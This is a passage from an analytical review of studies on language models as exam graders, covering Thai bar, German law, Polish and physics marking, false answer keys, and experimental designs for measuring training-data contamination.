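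| Quality of reasoning | Conclusion matches | Conclusion differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | No tier |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | No tier |

Under the regulation, a right conclusion with unusable reasoning earns less than a wrong conclusion with good reasoning. It does not define "acceptable" or "good" or assign points to particular legal steps, so examiners have to rely on their training and experience.

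### The dispute over Section 1023/1

In the question on directors' authority, a company has replaced its directors and registered the change, but the government has not yet published it in the Royal Gazette. Two of the former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The gold answer to part (a) is that the seller can demand the price from the company. Section 1023 normally allows a company to rely on the registered change, but under Section 1023/1 it cannot do so against an outsider who acted in good faith. In part (b), the new directors order refrigerators from another seller, and that contract also binds the company. Each part is worth five points.

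Three of the five answers reached the right conclusions but, according to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, left out Section 1023/1. The examiners disagreed sharply about these three answers. The table also shows the marks from the three grading models later used for the ablation.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
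| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A wrote that answer 1 omitted the decisive provision, Section 1023/1, and deserved minimal credit. Examiner B thought the answer implied the provision without naming it and that the reasoning supported the conclusion. B had marked this question for all 50 candidates and, according to the paper's description of the prompt, had also written its gold answer, which includes Section 1023/1. B still gave 6 or 7 points to answers without it.

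Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings legitimate because the regulation has no rule on missing citations. But it requires graders to mark each issue separately, and Section 1023/1 matters only in part (a). If the reasoning in part (a) is unusable and the reasoning in part (b) is good, and each part is scaled to five points, part (a) would earn at most 0.5 and part (b) between 3.5 and 4, for a total of roughly 4. A's marks are well below that. A may have found other faults in part (b), but the missing section alone does not seem to justify a mark of 1 for the whole question.

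### Why most models sided with the majority

The researchers classified the 26 models by their average mark on the three disputed answers, counting 3 or less as close to A and 5 or more as close to B and C. Twenty-two models were close to B and C, three fell in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano was close to A. Of the 22, 16 had averages within the range that B and C gave, 6 to 8, while four were slightly below it and two were above it.

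In their explanations for answer 1, all three models accepted the conclusions and most of the reasoning, then took off points for the missing section. This is closer to B and C's approach than to A's, although the models were a little stricter than B or C.

The study doesn't establish why partial credit was so common. The models can't have been trained on these examiners' marks, which didn't exist before the study. They may have learned from other marked scripts that a missing citation usually loses a few points, or they may have followed the rule about marking each issue separately. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a benchmark's grader by its agreement with most examiners will exclude one that marks like A. That could explain how lenient graders end up in benchmarks, but not these results, because the researchers didn't choose the 26 models that way.

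A grader can also reach the majority's mark for a bad reason. Claude gave answer 2 a 7, the same mark as B and C, and its explanation credited the candidate with relying on Section 1023/1. Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro both wrote that the answer did not state the section explicitly. If they were right, Claude read the provision into the answer, perhaps because the gold answer in its prompt named it.

Some smaller models graded more crudely. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks whenever the conclusion was right. It was one of the 22 models close to B and C, yet its marks across all 15 answers correlated at −0.21 with B's. GPT-5.4 Nano gave the disputed answers 5.5, 1 and 0.5, but its marks on the full set correlated at only 0.22 with A's.

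### Withholding the regulation or the gold answer

For the ablation, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded the 15 answers again with one input missing. One prompt had the gold answer but no tier definitions, and the other had the regulation but no gold answer. The examiners had both inputs throughout.

| Graders | Regulation | Gold answer | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
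| Three models | Yes | Yes | 0.77 |
| Three models | No | Yes | 0.57 |
| Three models | Yes | No | 0.47 |
| Three examiners | Yes | Yes | 0.36 |

Removing either the regulation or the gold answer made the models agree less with each other, and removing the gold answer had the larger effect. One mark changed by 3.5 points without the gold answer, and GPT-5.4 Pro's average shifted by 0.87 points without the regulation. The paper's text puts alpha at about 0.5 to 0.6, "between the two extremes", for grading with the regulation but no gold answer. But the researchers tested that condition, and their table gives 0.47.

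Akarajaradwong and colleagues infer that the gold answer only partly explains the models' alignment, because their 0.47 is still higher than the examiners' 0.36. They offer this as a partial answer to the concern that the models had learned familiar legal patterns in training.

### Agreement among models and agreement with examiners

The models' alphas measure only how much the models agree with each other, but the inference is about why they mark like examiners B and C. Three models could agree less with each other without agreeing less with the examiners, for example if each model's marks moved closer to a different examiner's.

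The study lists every mark the three models and the three examiners gave when all inputs were available, so the two kinds of agreement can be compared directly. The table below gives the average squared difference between two graders' marks for the same answer, calculated from those figures.

| Pair of graders | All 15 answers | Without the three disputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two examiners | 5.97 | 2.06 |
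| A model and an examiner | 3.50 | 2.27 |
| Two models | 1.17 | 1.31 |

On the 12 undisputed answers, a model differed from an examiner about as much as two examiners differed from each other. The models agreed with each other much more closely than they agreed with the examiners. Across all 15 answers, correlations were also similar, averaging 0.63 between a model and an examiner and 0.60 between two examiners.

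The researchers do not report these comparisons for the ablation, or the models' marks on the three disputed answers when the gold answer was missing. Those marks would be the best test of the inference. If the models still gave about 6 points without seeing the gold answer, something else would have to explain their leniency, but if their marks scattered, the gold answer would explain much more.

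### What the models still know without the prompt

The ablation measures the effect of removing the regulation or the gold answer from the prompt, not the effect of having seen them in training. The gold answers were new, so the models should not have seen those exact texts. The models may have seen the regulation and the Code, but any such exposure was the same in every condition. A model that had learned the regulation in training could still apply parts of it when the prompt omitted the tiers.

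Without the gold answer, a grading model has to work out the relevant Thai law itself. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gives some idea of how well newer models can do this. It tested 33 models on 500 unpublished questions based on Thai court decisions. With no legal text in the prompt and no search, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.90. None of the 6,157 sections that Claude Fable 5.1 cited was invented. The court decisions are public, so part of this performance may come from training on them.

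The three grading models in the ablation are older and were not among the 33, but their own exam results suggest that they could supply part of a missing gold answer. On the directors question they scored 7, 6 and 7. On the partnership question Claude scored 6, Gemini 9 and GPT-5.4 Pro 2. If the models rely on their own answers when the key is missing, they should disagree most about the partnership question. This prediction can't be checked because the study reports alpha for each question only when the models had all the inputs.

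Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that a model's exam result does not predict how it behaves as a grader, because models with lower exam scores leaned more towards examiners B and C relative to A. That pattern does not measure how well a model agrees with all three examiners. Of the eight models that sat the exam, the three with the highest scores also had the highest average correlations with the examiners, from 0.57 to 0.68. Across all eight, exam score correlates with this average at about 0.68. With so few models this could be chance, but it fits the finding cited by Nagl that models grade best where they can answer the question themselves.

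The remaining alpha of 0.47 could have arisen without contamination. Some of the 15 answers were much better than others, and any competent reader would put the best above the worst. Legal knowledge, the regulation in the prompt and similar training could also have helped. Contamination with older exam questions is still possible, since the ablation did not remove what the models had learned from them.

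A condition without the regulation or the gold answer would have shown how far the models agree given only the question and the candidate's answer. Removing the regulation alone lowered alpha by 0.20, and removing the gold answer alone by 0.30. If these losses added up, removing both would leave alpha at 0.27, below the examiners' figure. Alpha might be higher if the two documents help only in combination, or lower if each can partly replace the other.

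### How much weight the comparison with examiners can bear

The examiners' alpha is only 0.36 largely because of examiner A's marks for three answers. Those answers account for nearly three-quarters of the squared disagreement among the examiners. Without them, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models given all inputs. If all 15 answers are kept and A is excluded, alpha for the other two examiners is 0.76.

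So it means little that the models without the gold answer scored higher than the full group of examiners. Their 0.47 would be far below the agreement between B and C. A may have been right to mark strictly, and three examiners are too few to establish what is normal among Thai examiners. But the human figure is a poor standard for judging what the models retain without a key if one person's marks on three answers can move it this much.

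The sample is also small, with only 15 answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues resampled them with replacement 5,000 times and recalculated alpha each time. With all inputs, the 95% intervals run from 0.54 to 0.91 for the models, from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners, and from 0.03 to 0.76 for the difference between the two groups. These intervals may be too narrow, because only five candidates wrote the 15 answers, and answers by the same person are likely to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

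The ablation figures have no intervals. The figure without the regulation, 0.57, lies inside the models' full-input interval, and the figure without the gold answer lies just below it. This comparison may understate the evidence for a drop, because the same models graded the same answers in each condition. Resampling the differences between conditions would be a fairer test. The margin of 0.11 over the examiners is much more doubtful than the drop, because it is barely a quarter of the full-input difference, and the interval for that difference almost reaches zero.

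The ranking of the two ablations is also uncertain. Leaving out a single answer gave the models a full-input alpha between 0.67 and 0.82, depending on which answer was left out. One answer can therefore change alpha by 0.10, which equals the difference between withholding the regulation and withholding the gold answer.

The three models graded the answers three more times with all inputs, and alpha stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.30.

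The choice of models matters more. Alpha with all the inputs was only 0.56 among the 22 models that marked close to B and C, and 0.57 among the eight that had sat the exam. The researchers chose the three ablation models before collecting any marks, so they didn't select them for agreement. Still, the three agreed unusually well, and other models might lose more or less when the gold answer is missing.

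### After the release of the questions

The researchers have since published the questions and gold answers, all 150 candidate answers, the examiners' marks and 1,164 of their comments. Other groups can now repeat the grading and run the missing conditions, but only models trained before the release are protected against contamination. A later model's training data may include the gold answer on Section 1023/1 and show that two of the three examiners forgave its omission. The model could then agree with the majority from memory, even without the regulation or the gold answer in its prompt.

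Developers train on this kind of material. *OpenThai 2.0 Legal* (Viriyayudhakorn, 2026) describes a Thai legal model, released in July 2026, whose developers first trained it to recite statutes and then trained it on 16,436 exam answers and Thai bar essays. The announcement does not identify the essays, so there is no evidence that they include those from the study. The training seems to have taught the model little it could apply to new questions. In *NitiBench+* it scored 1.18 out of 10 from memory, while the model it was built from scored 1.23.

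*NitiBench+* uses the same three grading models as the ablation and takes the median of their marks. It cites the Thai bar study for the comparison of these graders with human examiners. That comparison used 15 answers to three questions, all on partnership and company law, while *NitiBench+* covers 17 areas of law. The *NitiBench+* graders always receive the gold answer, so the relevant results from the Thai bar study are those with all inputs, not those from the ablation.

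The new benchmark is better protected against later exposure. Its 500 test questions remain private, and another 498 questions are public and contain a canary string. The researchers selected both sets in the same way and tested 13 models on them. No model's two scores differed by more than 0.16 points. A future model that scores much higher on the public set has probably trained on it.

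## Adding, withholding and falsifying the answer key in other exams

In the Thai bar study, withholding the gold answer made three grading models agree less with each other, but the researchers did not report whether the models also agreed less with the examiners. Studies of German law exams and English physics questions report agreement with human markers with and without a key in the prompt. Two studies also put a false key in the prompt to test whether a grader relies on the key or on its prior knowledge.

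### Adding a rubric or a sample solution

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) used 27 models to grade two sets of unpublished student scripts on the German scale of 0 to 18 points. The criminal-law set contains 71 take-home answers, averaging about 6,600 words, to a single case about an altered vehicle inspection sticker, a crash and a false alibi. Students had several months to write them. The public-law set contains 16 answers, averaging about 1,500 words, to a five-hour mock exam about a city's ban on feeding pigeons.

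Each model graded every script three times with each of four prompts. The simplest prompt contained the case, the student's answer, the range of grades and the output format. The other three added instructions based on the instructor's guidance to human markers, along with the rubric, the sample solution or both. The table shows QWK with the human grades for five of the models, first for criminal law and then for public law.

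| Grading model | Neither | Rubric | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.88 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 / 0.22 | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.27 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.09 / 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.28 | 0.17 / 0.41 | 0.15 / 0.47 |

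GPT-5 had the highest QWK of all 27 models, at 0.60 in criminal law and 0.91 in public law. The plain prompt in the first column also lacked the marking instructions, so that column is not a clean baseline, and the other three are easier to compare. Adding the sample solution to the rubric raised GPT-5's QWK by 0.04 in criminal law and 0.07 in public law. Adding the rubric to the sample solution raised it by 0.21 and 0.12.

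Al Zubaer and colleagues think the rubric helps more than the sample solution because it assigns points. The sample solution describes a perfect answer in detail but leaves the grader to decide what each part is worth. Nagl also concludes that a task-specific rubric does the most to align grading models with human markers. On four American law exams cited in *GradeLegal*, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professors' at up to 0.93 with a detailed rubric and up to 0.80 without guidance.

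More material did not always help. GPT-5.1 did best with the plain prompt in both subjects, and in public law its QWK fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when it had both documents. GPT-5-mini did better with the rubric alone than with both. In the paper's results, 13 of the 27 models in criminal law and 10 in public law did better with one document than with two, although the paper describes a steady improvement as information is added. Many of these differences are within the variation between runs, but GPT-5.1's drop in public law is much larger.

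The study doesn't explain GPT-5.1's results. With the rubric, its criminal-law grades had a correlation of 0.45 with the human grades, three times its QWK. It therefore ranked the scripts partly correctly, but its grades were too high, too low or too bunched together. Adding the sample solution also lowered the correlation, to 0.31, so a change in harshness can't be the whole explanation.

### How much the German figures can bear

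GPT-5's QWK of 0.91 equals the average agreement between the course instructor and assistants who marked with his rubric. But it comes from 16 scripts on a single case, and Al Zubaer and colleagues call it preliminary. Random grades on those scripts produced QWK values with a standard deviation of 0.37. Prompt wording can also matter as much as the documents. In an earlier study, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same scripts, rubric and solution but different prompts, and its QWK was 0.76 instead of 0.88.

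Even with both documents, GPT-5 came within one point of the human grade on only 42% of the criminal-law scripts, compared with 67% in public law. The criminal-law answers were four times as long, and the task was more open-ended. A legal expert also wrote the criminal-law rubric afterwards, so it may not match the weights the original markers had in mind. In public law, the models received the instructor's own rubric, which he had used for grading.

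High agreement can also hide a shared mistake, as with the incomplete CILEX answer. German law does not allow an examiner to mark a defensible solution wrong just because it differs from the sample solution. Nagl found no study that had tested a grading model on such defensible alternatives.

Because the scripts and answer keys were unpublished, the models are unlikely to have seen them or the grades in training. The experiment therefore mainly compares A(0,1) with A(0,0), and so tests the prompt effect. GPT-5's 0.58 in public law with the plain prompt probably comes from general knowledge of German law and of how German examiners grade. Some of that knowledge may come from other published exams, which the study could not remove from the model's training. Older models had much less of this knowledge. When an earlier study had Llama 3 and Mixtral grade the criminal-law scripts without a rubric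 or a solution, the best correlation was about 0.06.

The researchers have since released the public-law rubric and solution with their code, so a newer model might do well on the plain prompt because its training data included them. The students' scripts and the criminal-law materials remain private.

### A grader that passed failing judgments

Having the correct solution does not guarantee sound marking. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from the facts of a case. The models could search earlier rulings and legal commentary, which human candidates could not. The official examining committee marked the three judgments out of 100. GPT-4o then marked them using the committee's criteria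 and, according to the paper, the correct legal analysis.

| Judgment written by | Total from committee | Total from GPT-4o | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. The committee found that Claude's judgment cited articles that do not exist, yet GPT-4o gave it almost full marks for its use of legal provisions. The two sets of marks were much closer on language and style, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave 8 to each. GPT-4o seems to have rewarded judgments that looked professional. Some committee members also thought the judgments looked professional before they read the reasoning closely.

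The criteria probably contributed to the failure, because they assigned 30 points to legal provisions and 30 to factual analysis without listing which provisions or facts should earn them. The German rubrics, by contrast, connected points to particular elements of the answer. GPT-4o was also a weak grader in *GradeLegal*, even with both documents. It is unclear how GPT-4o used the correct analysis, because the paper describes the grading workflow in terms of the criteria and scoring instructions and doesn't mention the analysis there.

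Karp and colleagues did not have GPT-4o mark the judgments without the solution, so the study can't show how the solution affected its marking. Three failing scripts are also too few to show whether GPT-4o would have given a good judgment a higher mark.

Memory of this exam can't explain the high marks, because the exam was new in 2025 and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Earlier exam papers are public and GPT-4o may have trained on them, but if it did, it didn't learn from them to mark like the committee.

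On the multiple-choice part, the three candidate models averaged 71.1% on 249 questions from earlier exams and 66.7% on the 50 questions from 2025, without any reference material. Exposure to the old questions could explain this gap. But the committee told the researchers that the exams differed in difficulty, and a model's score on only 50 questions has a standard error of almost seven points.

### Public and unpublished physics questions

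Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in physics, reported in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. They had five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) mark the same answers, and averaged their marks to form a committee. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written all the answers for an earlier study. The 1,151 questions with public solutions come from university textbooks and from GCSE and A-level papers, the exams that English pupils sit at about 16 and 18. The other 771 come from Durham University exams, whose solutions the university doesn't publish.

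The models marked the public questions with no solution (blind), with the official solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the false solutions by making one mechanical change to each correct solution, such as multiplying a result by ten, flipping its sign or choosing a different multiple-choice option. The error in the table is the average difference between the committee's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

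| Questions | Solution in the prompt | Error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None | 0.127 | 0.867 |
| Public | Correct | 0.083 | 0.898 |
| Public | False | 0.316 | 0.758 |
| Unpublished | None | 0.216 | 0.650 |

Giving the committee the correct solution cut its error by about a third, mainly by helping the models notice mistakes. Nearly all of the improvement came from answers that the human markers did not consider fully correct. The overall figures imply that the error on these 499 answers fell from about 0.19 to 0.08. On the other 652, the error was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it.

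For example, GPT-3.5 calculated the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool as about 4.2 million newtons, leaving out the pressure of the air above the water. The published solution is 28 million newtons. All five models gave the wrong answer full marks when they weren't given the solution. This happened on 13 questions without the solution and on only two with it.

The solutions to those 13 questions were public, and a model that had memorised them and compared them with the answers should have caught the errors. At least for these questions, the models either did not remember the published solution or did not use it. Adding the official solution also increased the number of fully correct answers to which all five models gave zero, from 9 to 12, probably because the models sometimes treated its wording or number as the only acceptable one.

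### Why the gap between the two sets isn't an exposure effect

Without a solution in the prompt, the committee's QWK was 0.867 on public questions and 0.650 on unpublished ones. The difference of 0.217 cannot be attributed solely to training on the public solutions, because the sets also differ in other ways that affect agreement.

| | Public questions | Unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Mostly 1 or 2 marks | Mostly 3 to 6 marks |
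| Level | School exams and university textbooks | University exams, up to advanced condensed matter physics |
| Source of the answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 for 355, GPT-4 for 416 |
| Human marks | Majority of three markers who had the published answer | One mark from the person who set the question |

Longer questions give markers more chances to disagree about partial credit. In both sets, the models' errors grew with the number of marks available, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation in error. The human marks are also less reliable in the unpublished set. A majority vote of three markers removes some mistakes, but with a single marker, a grading model is counted as wrong whenever it avoids a mistake the marker made. GPT-4's errors may also be harder to spot than GPT-3.5's.

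The false-solution test gives another reason to think that the public questions are easier to mark. Even with misleading solutions in the prompt, the committee's QWK on the public questions was 0.758, well above its result on the unpublished questions with no solution in the prompt.

Exposure could still have had an effect. The correct solution raised the committee's QWK by only 0.031. In the simple model described earlier, the solution could be worth just 0.031 if the models remembered none of it, or 0.31 if they remembered nine-tenths of it, in which case exposure would have added 0.28. The swimming-pool question and the 12 others like it are evidence against near-complete memory, but they don't show how much the models remembered.

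Yeadon and colleagues had no solutions to include in the prompt for the unpublished questions, so they could not measure how much an answer key helps when the models are unlikely to have seen it before.

### Guidance for essays that markers could not rank

The physics study also tested essays on the history and philosophy of science, such as the debate between Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper. Each script had five essays of about 300 words, and five people marked every script. The models marked 55 scripts under three conditions: no guidance, the same guidance as the human markers, and that guidance plus five marked scripts as examples. The guidance listed course content and possible ideas to include, without assigning points to them. The table shows the committee's results.

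| Prompt | Average error (out of 100) | Rank correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Guidance | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Guidance and five marked scripts | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The guidance hardly changed the error and did not improve the ranking. The five marked scripts cut the error by three-quarters, to less than half the average difference between two human markers, but the ranking was still no better than chance.

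The models needed very little judgement to achieve the low error. The researchers chose the examples to represent the 5th to the 95th percentile of human marks, but the examples' average marks ranged only from 61 to 71. A grader that gave every script 66 would have been within about five points of the human average for nine scripts out of ten. The examples showed the models where marks usually fall. Training a grader on an exam's old marked scripts could likewise lower its error without making it any better at telling good essays from bad ones.

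A modest improvement in ranking from the guidance could easily have gone unnoticed because the human marks were so unreliable. Two markers' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.05, and the reliability of one marker's marks was 0.035. Averaging five markers raises the reliability to about 0.15, so even an error-free grader would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.39. With 55 scripts, each correlation also has a margin of error of about ±0.26.

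DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the essays six times and ranked them similarly each time, with an average correlation of over 0.8 between runs. Its standard was fairly stable but did not match the human average. The experiment can't show whether that standard came from published essays, general writing conventions or something else.

### False keys and the four pairings

The physics models often marked correct answers wrong because a false solution contradicted them. The swapped-reference experiments by Lee and colleagues seem to show the opposite, because graders rejected answers that matched the false key. For each test, the researchers take a question and replace its true answer with a false one. They then write one candidate answer that matches the true answer and another that matches the false one.

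For example, Gianluigi Buffon won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. In the false key, the answer is Joyce John II, a name taken from an unrelated question. This gives four pairings.

| Key in the prompt | Candidate's answer | Verdict that follows the key |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect |
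| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct |

In this test, a grader is accurate if it marks by the key, even when the key is false. The accuracy gap is the grader's average accuracy over the first two pairings, which use the true key, minus its average over the last two, which use the false key. A gap near zero means the grader follows either key equally well, while a large gap means its own knowledge interferes with its marking.

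On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 48.7 points, from 98.5% with the true key to 49.8% with a randomly chosen false one. GPT-5's fell only 2.3 points, from 97.6% to 95.3%. The separate pairings show a clear pattern for GPT-4o, although its overall 49.8% looks like guessing. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that followed the false key on SciQ.

| Grading model | True answer, which should be marked incorrect | False answer, which should be marked correct |
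|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning version) | 24.0 | 92.7 |

GPT-4o rejected most answers that contradicted either the key or its built-in knowledge. When the key was false, hardly any answer could agree with both. Qwen3-4B made the opposite mistake, usually accepting answers that agreed with either the key or the facts.

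### Why graders follow some false keys and override others

The physics and swapped-reference experiments mostly tested different pairings. In physics, the revealing cases were in the third pairing, where a correct answer is marked against a false solution. GPT-4o followed the false key 85.5% of the time in that pairing. It failed mainly in the fourth pairing, where the answer repeats the false key, which the physics answers would rarely have done except by accident. The same grader could therefore follow the false key in one study and override it in the other.

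The models marking physics answers did not follow the false solutions completely either. On the 652 fully correct answers, the error ranged from about 0.29 for the best model to 0.60 for the worst. If a model had marked strictly by the false solution, its error on one-mark questions should have been close to 1. Some false solutions may have kept much of the correct written explanation, but the models probably also relied on their own knowledge of physics some of the time.

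The difference is partly due to the instructions. In the physics study, the models were told to compare each answer with the supplied solution and to be strict, but they could give credit for a clearly correct alternative method. In the swapped-reference study, the standard instruction was to compare the answer with the key, with no mention that the key might conflict with what the model knew. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge only by the key and ignore outside knowledge, its gap on SciQ fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Showing it worked examples with false keys did not reduce the gap, which was 49.2 points.

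The gap also depends on the strength of the model's prior belief. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the gap almost disappeared when the researchers used the model's own wrong answer as the false key. It was larger when the false key named a famous person and on questions about facts that never change. It was smaller on facts that change quickly, where a model's memory is less reliable.

A false key is also easier to accept when it looks plausible. GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 22.0 points with plausible false answers, less than half the gap with random ones. Most of the false physics solutions would have looked plausible, because a grader may have to redo the calculation to notice that a result is ten times too large. The same models had given most of the correct answers full marks when the prompt contained no solution, so they could recognise a correct answer but often followed a plausible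 false solution instead.

Newer models seem to follow keys more closely, at least in OpenAI's series. The gap on SciQ was 48.7 points for GPT-4o, 41.1 for GPT-4.1 and 2.3 for GPT-5. The physics study used GPT-5.2 and other models from the same period. Larger models don't necessarily follow keys more closely, since Qwen2.5-32B had a larger gap than Qwen2.5-7B. Models of similar age also differ. When given false physics solutions, Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.216 and Grok 4.1 had an error of 0.384.

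Reasoning before marking has no consistent effect. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to work step by step cut its error with false physics solutions from 0.369 to 0.253, but a DeepSeek model trained to reason had an error of 0.391. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's gap on SciQ to 66.2 points with random false keys and lowered it to 17.8 with plausible ones. In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the key was "Bing Russell". GPT-4o reasoned that the key was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected the answer that matched the key.

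The two studies also define success differently. Yeadon and colleagues count following a false solution as an error because they compare the model's marks with human marks based on correct physics, whereas Lee and colleagues count this as correct because they test whether the model follows the key. GPT-5's small gap therefore makes it reliable as a grader when the key is right but risky when the key contains a mistake.

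A grader that overrides the key it was given is using something it learned in training. GPT-4o's results do not show that it trained on SciQ, though, because the same facts appear in science textbooks. GPT-5's small gap does not mean that it learned fewer of the true answers, since it may have learned them all and still marked by the key.

When an exam board corrects a published marking scheme, a grader like GPT-4o might keep using the old version if it has memorised it, while one like GPT-5 would probably apply the correction.

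## Designs that isolate the effect of exposure

To measure what a grading model gains from training on an answer key, researchers need questions that differ only in whether the key was public. Existing exams rarely include such questions. In the physics study, for example, the public and Durham questions also differed in length, level and number of human markers. An exam board could produce better-matched questions if it planned the experiment before publishing anything.

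### The matched experiment

Suppose a board writes 200 short law questions in 100 pairs. The two questions in a pair cover the same topic, are about the same length and carry the same marks. Examiners write a marking scheme and a gold answer for each question. Students then write five scripts per question, and two examiners mark each script independently.

Next, the board tosses a coin for each pair to decide which question to publish with its answer key. It keeps the other question private, along with all 1,000 scripts and their marks. Once AI companies have had time to collect the published material, researchers test older models, whose training ended before publication, and newer models, whose training data may include it. Every model marks every script twice, once with the key in the prompt and once without.

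When a coin toss decides which questions are published, only chance can make them easier to mark than the private ones. Researchers who start from published exams have to match published and private questions themselves, and *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) notes that such after-the-fact comparisons can show only a correlation. Topic and length are easy to match. Difficulty is harder to match, because a study of graders needs questions whose scripts are equally hard to mark, even if the questions aren't equally hard to answer. Disagreement between examiners is one guide. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs of contamination in a model's internal activity, measures difficulty by the share of older reference models that answer an item correctly. It also warns that a false gain can appear when researchers sort items and measure accuracy on the same data. For the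 same reason, the older models used for matching shouldn't also serve as the baseline.

The numbers below are invented. They show QWK with the examiners' marks for one older and one newer model.

| Key in prompt | Questions | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Published | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| No | Private | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Yes | Published | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
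| Yes | Private | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The older model scores 0.04 better on the published questions although it never trained on their keys, so those questions are easier to mark. Without the key in the prompt, the newer model improves on the older one by 0.16 on the published questions and 0.07 on the private ones. The newer model could not have memorized the private keys, so the 0.07 is general progress and the remaining 0.09 is the exposure effect. With the key in the prompt, the exposure effect is only 0.01.

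The same table shows the prompt effect, which is the gain from adding the key to the prompt. It is 0.22 for the older grader on both sets. For the newer grader, it is 0.20 on private questions but 0.12 on published ones. The interaction between the two effects is −0.08, because supplying the key cuts the exposure effect from 0.09 to 0.01. In the simple model of memory described earlier, the newer grader recovers about 45% of the key's benefit from training (0.09 of 0.20).

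A study with only part of this table would get the effect of exposure wrong. If it tested only the newer model, it would find a gap of 0.13 between published and private questions, but 0.04 of that comes from the difference in difficulty. If it compared both models on only the published questions, it would find a gain of 0.16, which includes 0.07 of progress.

### Progress between model generations

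Running both models on the same questions removes any difference in difficulty that affects them equally, but not the effect of general progress. The private questions measure that progress, but subtracting it isolates the effect of exposure only if the newer model would have improved equally on both sets without exposure. If the published questions involved more calculation, and the newer model had improved mainly at calculation, the table could show an exposure effect of 0.09 without the model remembering any of the published material.

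Comparing two model generations that both predate publication tests the design. The newer model's gain should be the same on the published and unpublished questions. If it is larger on the published questions, progress is uneven and comparing models from before and after publication is unreliable.

Most public benchmarks have too few older models to compare models released before and after the benchmark. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this comparison with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but nine of the benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean. A larger set of 69 models added only a handful of old, weak ones. With the larger set, the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how the researchers averaged the questions. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark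 released midway through the range of the models' training dates, because exposed and clean models then overlapped in ability.

Testing one model on older and newer material can also mix the effect of exposure with other differences between the two sets. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's predictions scored 0.744 for periods it might have read about and 0.728 for later periods, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.053 to 0.085. The paper does not treat that interval as a limit on contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

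Some published keys may also never reach the newer model's training data. If only half reached it, the experiment would measure the effect of publishing a key, which is smaller than the effect of training on it.

### Planting the keys

Researchers can train an open model on a random half of the answer keys instead of waiting for a new generation of models. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) applied this design to candidate models, fine-tuning four small ones on 100 of 200 GSM8K mathematics questions. They repeated the training four times and compared the change in accuracy on the leaked questions with the change on the unleaked ones. Because each model answers both halves, general changes in the model largely cancel out.

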